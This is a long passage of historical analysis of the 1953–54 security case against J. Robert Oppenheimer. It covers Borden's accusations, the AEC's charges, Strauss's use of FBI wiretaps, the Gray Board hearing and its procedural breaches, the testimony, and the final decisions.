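| 3 | 4 | Hiring Communists at Los Alamos, turning against the hydrogen bomb on the day of Hiroshima, and wanting to disband the laboratory after the war |
| 4 | 5 | Using his influence after the war against the hydrogen bomb, more bomb material, more uranium, and atomic power |

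Seven of the 22 items in Borden's letter, including all of the last group, are about weapons and energy policy. Borden treated them as the same sort of evidence as payments to the Communist Party. He reasoned that by 1942 Oppenheimer had probably been a committed enough Communist to offer the Soviets information or agree to provide it, and that he had probably been a spy ever since. Borden concluded that Oppenheimer had therefore probably "acted under a Soviet directive" when he advised the government. A reader who accepted the early part of this argument would see any advice that Borden disliked as part of Oppenheimer's work for the Soviets.

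Advice is evidence of spying only if a spy would be more likely than an honest adviser to give it. The seven other GAC members at the October 1949 meeting had given the same advice as Oppenheimer, and three of the AEC's five commissioners largely agreed. Borden could have answered that Oppenheimer led them to that view, and he did write that Oppenheimer had "oriented or dominated" key policies across the government.

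Some of Borden's claims were wrong. He accused Oppenheimer of opposing every postwar effort to produce more bomb material and obtain more uranium, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues had asked for both in the 1949 report. Borden objected to Oppenheimer's opposition to atomic power projects, including nuclear-powered aircraft. According to the National Park Service, Borden's own ideal weapon was a nuclear-powered aeroplane carrying hydrogen bombs. He also allowed little to count in Oppenheimer's favour. When the donations appeared to end in 1942, Borden wrote that Oppenheimer had either stopped giving or found "a new channel not yet discovered".

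People who knew the file were mostly unimpressed by Borden's letter. The FBI spent a week on it and judged that Borden had distorted many of his points to make them more forceful, although it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff". A member of the Joint Committee's staff disputed many of them, according to *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes Gordon Gray, who chaired the board that later heard the case, as saying that the board had no evidence that Oppenheimer had been a spy.

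Even so, a former senior congressional official had now made the accusation in writing. Anyone who received it had to consider how doing nothing would look later.

### The blank wall

William Borden's letter accusing Oppenheimer arrived at a bad moment for the White House. On 6 November Eisenhower's attorney general, Herbert Brownell, had publicly accused Truman of knowingly protecting a Communist spy in the Treasury. The administration could hardly be seen to ignore a similar warning about one of its own consultants. Hoover informed the White House on 27 November, and Strauss found out three days later. Eisenhower heard from his defence secretary, Charles Wilson, on 2 December.

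The next day Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all classified information. He did not know whether the charge was true, and was somewhat relieved that the AEC security staff had a low opinion of Borden. He also saw that the order might be useless if Borden was right, because Oppenheimer already knew so much, and wrote in his diary that it would be like "trying to find a door for a burned-down stable".

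Oppenheimer was in Europe, giving lectures for the BBC and then visiting Chevalier in Paris. Strauss and Hoover gave instructions not to tell him. Over the next two weeks they discussed with the other commissioners and some of Eisenhower's advisers what to do. Strauss and Nichols, the AEC's general manager, hoped that Oppenheimer would resign once he saw the charges, which would avoid a public fight and give other scientists less to be angry about.

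Strauss and Nichols met Oppenheimer in Strauss's office on 21 December 1953. Strauss explained that new screening rules and a former official's warning had led to a review of Oppenheimer's file. They showed him a list of charges and raised the possibility of resignation, though it is not clear how fully they discussed the alternatives. They gave him less than a day to decide and did not let him take the list with him. He went to see two former AEC lawyers, Volpe, who was by then in private practice, and Herbert Marks. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the FBI had bugged Volpe's office at Strauss's request so that Strauss and Nichols could learn what Oppenheimer told his lawyers.

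Oppenheimer refused to resign. He wrote to Strauss the next day that resigning would mean agreeing that he was "not fit to serve this Government". He had no wish to keep an advisory post if the AEC did not need his advice, but he would not accept that he was unfit for public service. He later made the same distinction in his written answer to the charges, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954). He would probably have left without much trouble if the AEC had not tied his departure to a judgement about his character.

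### Twenty-four allegations

Nichols signed the formal charges on 23 December. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) sets them out in sixteen paragraphs, each beginning "It was reported". Historians usually count 24 allegations, 23 of which concern Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and his candour about them.

Some of the associations Nichols cited look trivial, such as Oppenheimer's place on the western council of the Consumers Union, which a congressional committee had called a Communist front, and his subscription to a Communist newspaper. Others were more substantial, including reported contributions of $150 a month to the Communist Party until April 1942. The most damaging allegation about his candour was that in 1943 he had waited months to report that Chevalier had approached him about information for the Soviets, and had then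 at first refused to name Chevalier.

Nichols did not repeat Borden's conclusion that Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent, but he wrote to him that, "until disproved", the allegations raised questions about his truthfulness, his conduct and "even your loyalty". Oppenheimer therefore had to clear himself of reports whose sources he might never see.

In the last paragraph of his letter, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb from 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, and had continued to do so after Truman's decision. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had discouraged other scientists from working on the bomb and had privately sent the GAC's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it. He wrote that the opposition, with Oppenheimer as its most effective member, had "definitely slowed down" the bomb's development.

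The other allegations dealt with people Oppenheimer had known before, during or soon after the war, and what he had told investigators about them. A board could in principle settle most of them by finding out what had happened. The hydrogen bomb allegation was the only one about his work as an adviser, and the facts alone would not settle it. Nobody disputed that he had objected to the bomb on moral grounds, since he had signed a statement that did so. The board would have to decide whether he had given his reasons honestly, whether his opposition had delayed the bomb, and how far an adviser may go in trying to persuade his colleagues. That meant reopening the debate of 1949 with Oppenheimer's clearance at stake.

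The allegation about Los Alamos was somewhat different, because the AEC had grounds to object if Oppenheimer had gone behind its back to discourage its staff. But those staff ran the weapons work, so even this was a complaint that an adviser had overstepped his role, not that secrets had reached an enemy.

The AEC's letter of charges nearly omitted Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Sullivan (2008), in *Harold Green; Drafted Oppenheimer Disloyalty Charges*, summarises the account that Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted the letter, gave the writer Philip Stern for a book published in 1969. Green had instructions not to include that opposition, but he tried adding a few questions about whether Oppenheimer had been truthful in explaining it, and his superiors left them in.

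The letter still shows traces of this purpose. Nichols quoted the GAC's estimate of a better than even chance of success within five years, and then accused Oppenheimer of claiming that the bomb was not feasible. Together, these suggest that Oppenheimer misrepresented his own technical opinion. But his doubts had grown in 1950 as the calculations got worse, and changing his mind did not make him dishonest. Most of this paragraph of the letter has little to do with truthfulness, since an adviser can be candid while arguing that a weapon is immoral.

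Green was uneasy about the case. He thought a superior who was supposed to act more or less as a judge was too eager to pursue it, and he noticed that the FBI was unusually keen to help. He left the AEC soon afterwards and later told his family that it had railroaded Oppenheimer. Nichols signed the letter, but he had narrower regrets. In his 1987 memoirs, he wrote that he was "not happy with the inclusion" of the hydrogen bomb and that he considered Oppenheimer loyal "in spite of his record".

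If Green remembered correctly, the men in charge did not set out to hold a hearing on Oppenheimer's 1949 advice, which counts against the simplest version of the story, that they put him on trial for opposing the hydrogen bomb. It is weaker evidence about their motives, since officials who wanted to remove a man for his advice would have had good reason to leave it out of the charges. Stern believed that without the hydrogen bomb paragraph, events would have been "profoundly different". The hearing surely would have been, but it is less clear that Oppenheimer would have kept his clearance, because the other 23 allegations would have remained.

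### The ways out

The AEC could have ended Oppenheimer's official influence at the agency without any finding about his character by letting his contract expire in June 1954. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, Strauss chose not to do this and had the charges drawn up instead.

The two sides had another chance to settle in early March 1954. Strauss told Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer, that he would do what he could to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored if Oppenheimer offered to resign. Oppenheimer's side suggested instead restoring the clearance and not using his services before it expired. Strauss and Nichols refused.

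Oppenheimer would have been out by July under either proposal, but the two would have affected his reputation differently. People would have taken a resignation as an admission and a restored clearance as an apology. Strauss's offer to restore his access, even briefly, in return for a resignation is also hard to reconcile with a serious fear that he would betray secrets.

There were some reasons not to let the matter drop. Zuckert reasonably argued that other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer and so reopen the question. Restoring a clearance with Borden's accusation unresolved would also have left the AEC open to criticism if the accusation became public.

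### Was the result decided in advance?

Those who defended the decision to act had a respectable case. Explaining his vote against Oppenheimer, Campbell traced the proceedings to Borden's "very grave accusations" and noted that Borden had seen the AEC's files and the FBI's reports. Nichols read Eisenhower's new order as requiring him to suspend anyone whose record might not meet its standard. That was a low threshold for suspension, and Oppenheimer's file almost certainly met it.

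McCarthy was also a danger. He later said he had held back on Oppenheimer because top officials assured him they would examine the case in detail. On 6 April 1954 he claimed on television that the hydrogen bomb had been delayed by eighteen months, and asked whether loyal Americans or "traitors in our government" had caused the delay. Four days later Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, wrote in his diary that they had to handle the Oppenheimer case "so that all our scientists are not made out to be Reds". White House officials could see a confidential hearing before three respectable men as the moderate choice.

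These reasons largely explain what Eisenhower did, but they explain much less of what Strauss did. Strauss had been warning the President about Oppenheimer for months before Borden wrote. Once a hearing was likely, he also acted like a prosecutor, although he would later vote on the case as one of the five commissioners. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he chose the members of the board himself, largely because they seemed likely to vote against Oppenheimer, and recruited Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer from outside the AEC, to present the case.

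Strauss also had the FBI's help in learning what Oppenheimer was planning with his lawyers, which a fair review of an old file did not require. The history cites McMillan's finding that the FBI's liaison officer, Charles Bates, delivered at least 273 reports from wiretaps to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. The *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* in Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb* indicate that the FBI probably tapped Oppenheimer's home telephone as well, and evidently had an informant at the Institute. Strauss later thanked Bates for coverage that had made the AEC "aware beforehand of the moves he was contemplating".

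There is less reason to think that Strauss planned a hearing from the start. He tried to get Oppenheimer to resign in December and again in March, because a hearing would be long and Strauss might lose. Borden wrote that he had acted entirely on his own initiative. So it is likely that Strauss had decided by mid-1953 that Oppenheimer should go, and that Borden's letter, the fear of McCarthy and Oppenheimer's refusal to resign turned that decision into a formal case.

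The remaining steps were procedural. According to the AEC's *Decision and Opinions*, Oppenheimer requested a hearing by telegram on 29 January, answered the charges on 4 March after three extensions, and learned the names of the board on 15 March. On 7 April, the day after McCarthy's broadcast, Eisenhower told reporters that the hydrogen bomb had not been delayed and that Strauss would surely have told him if it had. The public had not yet seen Nichols's letter, in which the AEC alleged that Oppenheimer and his allies had slowed the bomb's development. The hearing began on 12 April.

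## How was the hearing run, and which of its own rules did it break?

On the first morning, 12 April 1954, Gordon Gray said that his board was holding an inquiry, not a trial, according to the transcript published as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. In an inquiry, the people deciding the case gather the facts themselves, with help from any lawyers, whereas in a trial two sides argue before a judge or jury who should have had no prior exposure to the case. The AEC mixed the two procedures, because its lawyer, Roger Robb, behaved like a prosecutor while Oppenheimer had few of the protections a defendant has in a trial.

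### A week with the FBI files

William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, insisted that Strauss include at least one Democrat on the board, according to Herken's notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Gray, the president of the University of North Carolina, was a Democrat who had been Truman's Secretary of the Army. Thomas Morgan had run the Sperry Corporation, which made military instruments. Ward Evans, a chemistry professor, was the board's only scientist.

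The three board members spent the week before the hearing reading the FBI's material on Oppenheimer with Robb and his assistant, Arthur Rolander. Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer, asked to take part and was refused. An FBI file of this kind mixes rumours and informants' reports with established facts, so whoever helps a newcomer read it can strongly influence how they interpret it. Robb could point out connections between documents and suggest what they meant. Because Garrison had never seen the reports, he had no way of knowing which ones had impressed the board and could not offer innocent explanations for them.

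Robb studied the file with the board, although he went on to cross-examine Oppenheimer and call witnesses against him. One argument for this was that a board may reasonably study a file with its own lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), a newsletter published while the AEC was still considering its decision, describes Robb as counsel for the Gray Board. But Gray was also helping Robb. Herken, citing the AEC's official historians, writes that Gray was already passing him derogatory information about Oppenheimer a week before the hearing opened.

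### Lawyers without a clearance

Garrison and his two main colleagues, Herbert Marks and Samuel Silverman, had no clearances, which was partly their own doing. Garrison asked for one when he first met Nichols in January, changed his mind, and asked again in March. Marks was the most opposed on principle to applying, though Silverman thought he also realised the AEC would turn him down. Rolander had already told Nichols that Marks's dossier contained a great deal of derogatory information from a government job in the 1930s.

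When Garrison asked again, Strauss told Nichols to remind him of the January offer, to refuse him an emergency clearance, and not to hold up the hearing. The AEC had little security reason to hurry, since it had cut off Oppenheimer's access in December. But his contract was due to end on 30 June, and if the hearing were delayed past then, there would be no post to hold it about.

Gray therefore announced that anyone without a clearance would have to leave when the board took up classified matters. Robb and Rolander could stay. The Department of Energy lists six volumes of classified testimony in the full transcript, which it released sixty years later. The hydrogen bomb allegation depended more than any other on secret papers, so it was the one on which Oppenheimer was most likely to be without a lawyer.

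Even in open session, the two sides did not have equal notice of upcoming witnesses. On 23 April, after most of the defence's witnesses had testified, Robb told the board that he would not give Garrison the names of the AEC's witnesses in advance unless the board ordered him to.

### The wiretaps

There is good evidence that Strauss was receiving reports of Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers, because much of it comes from internal FBI memos that officials had no reason to invent. In a February 1954 memo, quoted in the notes to Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, an official acknowledged that the wiretap "discloses contacts between Oppenheimer and his attorneys" and explained that the Bureau had kept it going because Strauss found the results so valuable.

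Some people at the FBI were uncomfortable with the tap. William Branigan, who had worked on the Oppenheimer file for years, pointed out on 9 April that it had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". His superior replied that Strauss wanted it kept on for about two more weeks, until after the hearing. By then the FBI was listening to benefit one side in the case. Officials also worried that Oppenheimer's lawyers would use the tap for propaganda if they found out about it.

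Historians differ over whose telephone was tapped. In a foreword to McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Martin Sherwin writes that Strauss arranged a tap on the lawyer's line and that the conversations went to Robb. The documents Herken cites concern Oppenheimer's own telephones. Either tap would have picked up both sides of any call between Oppenheimer and his lawyer, so the difference matters little for the fairness of the hearing.

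It is harder to show that the taps changed the result. They revealed that Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter was privately advising the defence on strategy. In one monitored call, the widow of Admiral William Parsons, Oppenheimer's wartime deputy, told Oppenheimer that the charges had caused her husband's death. The FBI then obtained the admiral's medical records so that Robb could answer her if she testified, which she never did. The episode does show that the FBI used the taps to prepare Robb for a possible defence witness, which goes well beyond protecting secrets.

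### The recording from 1943

Robb's cross-examination began on 14 April and continued over three days, and his best material dated from 1943. The cross-examination takes up more than 120 pages of the printed transcript, going by the page numbers in the online guide to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

Early in 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that a mutual acquaintance, George Eltenton, could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer did not report this until August, when he told Boris Pash, an army counterintelligence officer, that an unnamed intermediary had approached three people on the project. He later told the FBI that Chevalier had approached only him. He did not know that Pash had recorded their conversation. The FBI had trouble finding the recording in 1954, until Nichols suggested looking in army files that Groves had handed over after the war.

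Robb asked Oppenheimer whether he had told Pash the truth. Oppenheimer said he had invented "a cock-and-bull story", and when Robb asked why, he replied, "Because I was an idiot." Robb then went through the details with him, using a transcript that Garrison had not seen, and got him to agree that he had told one falsehood after another.

A trial lawyer would admire this, and there was nothing improper in asking about the interview, which was central to the charges. But Oppenheimer answered some of the most damaging questions of the hearing from a transcript that his lawyer had not yet been able to study and that both sides later agreed was faulty. On 19 April the lawyers spent part of the day trying to establish what was said on the recording. On 3 May they put into the record a corrected text, the army's original typescript and an agreed table of corrections that fills about ten printed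 pages.

Advance notice would have helped Oppenheimer answer better, but it would have done less for his position. He admitted that he had lied to a security officer during the war, and no correction to the typescript changed that. Garrison wrote to a friend that August that Oppenheimer had probably just wanted to keep Chevalier out of it, but "was a bad liar and he got confused". Garrison had wanted to give the board this explanation, but Oppenheimer was reluctant to let him, for reasons Garrison never quite understood.

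### "Never be produced"

The second set of surprises concerned the GAC's hydrogen bomb report of October 1949. Oppenheimer maintained that he had opposed committing to build the Super at very high priority before anyone could weigh the alternatives. Robb asked whether the report and the majority annex had opposed the bomb at any time. Oppenheimer answered, "At that time," and added that the members had told the AEC their opposition was not permanent.

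Robb then read Oppenheimer the sentence from the annex he had signed: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." According to Time, Robb asked whether he took this to oppose only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program."

This was a fair test of his candour, because the words were his own and he had signed them. But the document was more mixed than Robb's questions implied, since in the main report the members had rejected an all-out effort only for the time being. Oppenheimer could reasonably say that the report as a whole, though not the annex, left room for a change of mind. He seems to have described his old position as somewhat milder than it was.

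Robb also asked about Seaborg, who had missed the committee's meeting. Oppenheimer said that the committee had not known Seaborg's views because there was no communication with him. Robb already had a letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer before the meeting, declining to oppose the bomb. When Robb produced it later that day, Oppenheimer conceded that his earlier answer had not been true.

Unlike Robb, Evans thought Oppenheimer must have forgotten the letter, because otherwise he would have known that the government had it and would never have denied hearing from Seaborg. That seems more likely than a lie the AEC could so easily expose. If the board had wanted to know what Seaborg thought in 1949, someone could have handed Oppenheimer the letter at the start. Robb instead asked first and produced it afterwards, which made Oppenheimer look evasive but revealed nothing new about the hydrogen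 bomb.

### Forty witnesses

Forty people testified, 32 for Oppenheimer and eight for the AEC. The Federation of American Scientists tallied the testimony in its newsletter, leaving out Oppenheimer and his wife, Katherine. By its count, 36 of the other 38 witnesses called him loyal, one was not asked about loyalty, and only William Borden directly accused him of disloyalty. Thirty said he was not a security risk, five said he was, and three were not asked directly.

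These numbers need careful reading because each side chose its own witnesses, and Oppenheimer's lawyers called four times as many. The newsletter's editors presented the figures on security risk as an interpretation of the testimony, and they had to fit some awkward answers into simple categories. Time, for instance, placed David Griggs, a geophysicist who had been the Air Force's chief scientist, among those who "bluntly questioned" Oppenheimer's loyalty.

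General Groves was the most awkward witness for the defence. He called Oppenheimer's wartime work magnificent and said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever consciously committed a disloyal act. Robb then asked whether Groves would clear him today. Groves read out the passage on clearances from the Atomic Energy Act and said that, as he understood it, he would not. He thought the law excluded anyone whose past associations might make him a danger, regardless of his performance or the country's need for him. "It is not a case of proving that the man is a danger," he said. Groves had ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943 on nearly the opposite principle, though that was during the war and before Congress passed the Act.

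Several defence witnesses attacked the premise of the case. James Conant tested the suggestion that Communist sympathies had led Oppenheimer to oppose the hydrogen bomb by considering his other advice, where such sympathies should also have shown. Oppenheimer had pressed for better ways of detecting Soviet atomic tests, for small atomic bombs to support ground troops, and for sending more American soldiers to Europe, none of which a Soviet sympathiser would have wanted. Conant's argument does not address the charges about candour, but it is a strong reply to Borden's theory that Oppenheimer had advised the government under Soviet direction.

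Isidor Rabi thought the AEC did not need a hearing. He told the board on 21 April that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy ...". He also considered the proceeding out of proportion to what Oppenheimer had achieved. The country had the atomic bomb and a whole series of others, he said, "and what more do you want, mermaids?" When Robb suggested that the board might have information Rabi lacked, Rabi answered that he had known Oppenheimer since 1929 and gave that great weight. Rabi could not assess the board's information because he had not read the file and Robb could not show it to him.

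On 23 April, Vannevar Bush told the board that it had made a serious mistake. He said Nichols's letter of charges could easily be read as "placing a man on trial because he held opinions". Ptak (2010), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes him as describing Oppenheimer as a man "being pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". When Gray asked what the board should have done, Bush replied that it should have refused to begin until it had a statement of charges making it very clear that Oppenheimer's opinions were not on trial.

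Bush had identified a step the board could easily have taken, although Gray could have said that Nichols, not the board, had written the letter and that most of it concerned other things. If the AEC had removed the hydrogen bomb paragraph, or limited it to the question of truthfulness that Harold Green said he was trying to raise, Robb would have had far less reason to spend hours on the GAC's advice.

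### The witnesses against him

At least six of the AEC's eight witnesses had opposed Oppenheimer in policy disputes. The scientists Wendell Latimer, Kenneth Pitzer, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, and Griggs and General Roscoe Wilson had fought him from within the Air Force. Only Pash, who had recorded the 1943 interview, and Borden came to the case mainly through security work, and Borden had also been a keen advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

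Wilson testified that Oppenheimer had resisted devices the Air Force considered essential for detecting a Soviet bomb. He said he had felt compelled to report to the Director of Intelligence "a pattern of action that was simply not helpful to national defense". According to papers cited in the notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Robb's team had also interviewed another high-ranking Air Force officer, who conceded that there was no evidence Oppenheimer had tried to sabotage long-range detection. The team dropped him from the witness list. The board therefore heard Wilson's suspicion without the other officer's concession, unless it knew of the concession from another source.

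Griggs told the board about ZORC, the supposed cabal of scientists that *Fortune* had described the year before. He said that Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written the name on a blackboard at a meeting. Zacharias returned on 4 May to deny this. The same day, Gray asked to put the *Fortune* article in the record, although Strauss and Finletter had both been involved in it.

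Griggs was not a careful witness. Diana Trilling (1954), in *Partisan Review*, describes Silverman asking him who had served on a State Department panel whose recommendations he disliked. Griggs cited the panel's minutes as his source and gave three different lists of names in a row. He had held his suspicions for years and was not necessarily lying about them, but his answers suggest that he had come to see several of Oppenheimer's allies as a single group without keeping track of who had done what.

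The most famous testimony was Teller's, on 28 April. As recorded in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal and would go on believing it until he saw "very conclusive proof to the opposite". When Robb asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, Teller said that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

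Gray pressed Teller on whether granting Oppenheimer clearance would endanger the country. Teller said that if the question was about intent, he saw no reason to deny clearance. If it was "a question of wisdom and judgment", as shown by Oppenheimer's actions since 1945, then it would be wiser not to grant it. He admitted that he was a little confused about the issue. When asked only about Oppenheimer's access to secrets, not the value of his advice, Teller said he believed there was no danger, but he based this on feelings and very limited knowledge. He also thought Oppenheimer's committee work had hindered more often than it helped, and he remarked that the AEC's committees could all go fishing without affecting the people doing the work.

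Together, Teller's answers make a case for a different adviser. He thought that Oppenheimer gave bad advice but would keep secrets, so on Commissioner Smyth's narrow test his testimony favoured Oppenheimer. Garrison made nearly this point in his brief, arguing that Teller's confusion about disagreement and security had also affected the majority's reasoning.

Kai Bird, a biographer of Oppenheimer, has claimed that Robb primed Teller the night before Teller testified, according to The New York Sun's *Move To Restore Reputation Of ‘Father of A-Bomb’*. Herken's notes confirm that the two met. Lawyers routinely prepare their witnesses, and Marks had also talked to Teller at length about Oppenheimer's wartime services. But Robb, unlike Marks, could draw on a secret file and on testimony from a closed hearing.

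### A promise to the witnesses

Gray assured each witness that the AEC would "initiate no releases about these proceedings". But on 15 June, two weeks before it decided the case, the AEC released the 992-page transcript, with classified passages removed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AEC consulted the witnesses first but apparently not Oppenheimer's lawyers, who learned of the release at noon that day and hurriedly put out their own briefs.

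The AEC pointed out that Oppenheimer's lawyers had already published some of the documents. Garrison had given the charges and Oppenheimer's reply to the *New York Times*, and Gray had scolded him for it on the second day. But the promise was to the witnesses, most of whom had published nothing. A member of Congress soon gave another explanation for the release. Commissioner Zuckert had lost a digest of the testimony on a train on 11 June, and the congressional member said the loss had prompted the release, although the digest turned up two days later in a lost-property office in Boston. Unnamed officials denied this explanation. Two other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that if the record was going to be public, the hearing should have been too.

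Publishing the transcript was a breach of faith, but it gave outsiders their only way to judge the board. Most criticism of the hearing since 1954 has started from that transcript.

### Two broken rules

In 2022 the Department of Energy identified two ways in which the AEC had broken its own procedures, one of which was private contact between the AEC's lawyers and the board. This contact gave Robb a chance to influence the three board members before Oppenheimer testified. Garrison could not rebut what was said in these discussions, even through cross-examination, because he did not know what it was.

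Sherwin considers it beyond serious question that the government's violations influenced the board's two-to-one vote. This is plausible, since one changed vote would have reversed the recommendation, but it is hard to prove. Evans read the same files with the same people and still voted for Oppenheimer. Morgan and Gray could have reached their conclusion from the open testimony, above all the Pash interview, without private help from Robb.

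The other breach came after the hearing. The board sent its findings to Nichols on 27 May. On 3 June the AEC refused to hear oral argument from Garrison but let him submit a brief by 7 June. The AEC's *Decision and Opinions* records that one commissioner considered this "another departure from the procedures". Garrison met the deadline. Five days later Nichols sent the commissioners his own recommendation against Oppenheimer, and the AEC did not show it to the defence.

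Garrison's brief had answered the four grounds on which the board's majority relied. Nichols's letter put much more weight on the Chevalier story than the board had, and added the argument that the AEC could do without Oppenheimer. Garrison could have disputed both points if he had seen them, the second easily, because many officials and scientists had just testified to Oppenheimer's value. Instead, Nichols, who had signed the charges, had the last word before the commissioners voted. At least one of them, Campbell, quoted the letter in explaining his vote. Still, the AEC decided by four to one, so a reply from Garrison would have had to change two votes to alter the outcome.

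### If the AEC had kept its rules

The AEC maintained that Oppenheimer had "a just hearing". Its *Decision and Opinions* noted that he had four lawyers, was present for every witness, could cross-examine them all, and could argue his case orally and in writing before the board. This was true, and many federal employees accused of disloyalty in those years got much less. But Oppenheimer could not question the informants behind the FBI's reports, who did not testify.

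The hearing would not have been a trial even if everyone had followed the rules. The board had to predict whether Oppenheimer might become a danger, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a defendant committed a particular act. Under Eisenhower's order, the board could rule against him merely because it had doubts. There was no jury, and the board could only make a recommendation to the agency that had brought the charges.

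The rules of evidence were also looser, allowing Robb to introduce material that a criminal court would normally have excluded. On 22 April he had the board read into the record an account of a press conference at which the Secretary of Defense had reportedly said he would not have Oppenheimer at the Pentagon. On the last day he introduced a one-paragraph affidavit from Ernest Lawrence, who had not testified. In it Lawrence reported something Vannevar Bush had supposedly told him in 1949, which Bush had contradicted in his own testimony.

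Earlier clearances and reviews did not protect Oppenheimer either. He had been cleared in 1943 and 1947, and in 1950 Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, reviewed his file again and was satisfied that he was loyal. Walter Whitman, who headed the Pentagon's Research and Development Board until 1953, recommended that year that Oppenheimer be reappointed as a consultant there. Whitman testified that, as best he could recall, the file he reviewed had contained everything in Nichols's letter except the hydrogen bomb item. The time limit for prosecuting Oppenheimer for lying to Pash had passed, but the government could still use the lie to take away his clearance at any point in the rest of his career.

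There are reasons for some of these differences. A government should be able to stop trusting someone before he betrays a secret, and new information can make an old clearance look unwise. But loose rules depend heavily on the fairness of the people applying them. Strauss had picked the board and asked the FBI to keep listening, and he then served as what the Nuclear Museum calls the "chief appellate judge". In a court, Garrison could have asked a judge with that history to stand aside.

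## Was he removed for his advice or for his past?

Between 27 May and 29 June 1954, the Gray Board, Kenneth Nichols and the AEC all found against Oppenheimer, but for different reasons. The board's majority held his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. Nichols and the commissioners said they did not, and cited his lies to security officers and his Communist friends. Oppenheimer's defenders have long suspected that these reasons were pretexts and that the real complaint was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

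| Who decided | Result | Main grounds | Weight given to the hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, for the Gray Board | Against, 2 to 1, 27 May | Disregard for security, openness to influence, lack of candour, conduct over the hydrogen bomb | One of four stated grounds |
| Evans, dissenting from the board | For | Loyal, with a mixed record of judgement | None, because he "did not hinder" the bomb |
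| Nichols | Against, 12 June | The Chevalier story, other false statements, Communist associations, obstruction | Used only as evidence about his truthfulness |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, for the AEC | Against, 4 to 1 with Murray, 29 June | "Fundamental defects" of character, and associations | Disclaimed, though one of six examples came from the 1949 debate |
| Murray, concurring | Against | Broke security rules and was therefore "disloyal" | Expressly rejected as a ground |
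| Smyth, dissenting | For | Loyal, and had never revealed a secret | Found no evidence for the charges |

### The Gray Board's report

All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal and credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", but Gray and Morgan still voted against him. Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a newspaper report from that June, gives their four grounds. They wrote that he had shown a serious disregard for the security system, was susceptible to influence, and had been less than candid with them in several instances. They also found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing" to make them doubt whether the country could safely use him again if he kept the same attitudes.

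The board had rejected much of the hydrogen bomb charge. According to the findings quoted in the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer did not openly oppose the project after Truman's decision or refuse to cooperate. But the board held that the work would have gone ahead more vigorously if he had supported it enthusiastically, "either before or after" Truman decided. Gray and Morgan added that his loyalty did not settle the matter, because "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the United States were affected".

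On this reasoning, an honest adviser can become a security risk by being persuasive. The majority went further in a passage quoted in TIME's *A Matter of Character*, worrying that Oppenheimer had used his influence on questions that were not purely technical, and in ways not necessarily related to "the strongest offensive military interests of the country". They had a fair complaint about advisers who mix technical and moral judgements, as the GAC did in 1949. But officials can deal with that by discounting the advice, and a preference for air defence over bombers is not evidence of whether a man will keep secrets.

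The majority also wrote that "no man should be tried for the expression of his opinions". Garrison answered that parts of their report did exactly that. The governing council of the American Physical Society made the same objection in a statement published by the American Institute of Physics, complaining that the board had cleared Oppenheimer of the specific hydrogen bomb charges and then reprimanded him for lack of enthusiasm.

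Gray and Morgan seem to have been uneasy about the result themselves. TIME quotes them as saying that, "in good sense", the government could simply stop using Oppenheimer as a consultant, which would leave no need to decide whether to clear him. Rabi had said much the same in his testimony. But Gray and Morgan believed that the AEC's regulations did not allow them to recommend this option.

Evans thought the failure to clear Oppenheimer would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". He wrote that Oppenheimer's judgement had been bad in some cases and excellent in others, and that he, Evans, could not ruin Oppenheimer's career over it. He added that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on largely the same information, and that Oppenheimer was, if anything, a smaller risk by 1954.

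### Nichols and the commissioners change the grounds

Ten days after the board's report became public, Nichols sent the AEC his own recommendation. He stated in one of its headings that the finding was not based on Oppenheimer's opinions. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes him as finding no "sinister motives" in Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb, either before or after Truman's decision. He had considered the testimony about the bomb only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer was truthful, and in that respect he found it "disturbing".

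Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, who signed the AEC's majority opinion, gave similar reasons. They cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and associations with Communists that went beyond "tolerable limits of prudence". They said the early associations would not have decided the case on their own, but had become important because he kept seeing such people, especially Chevalier.

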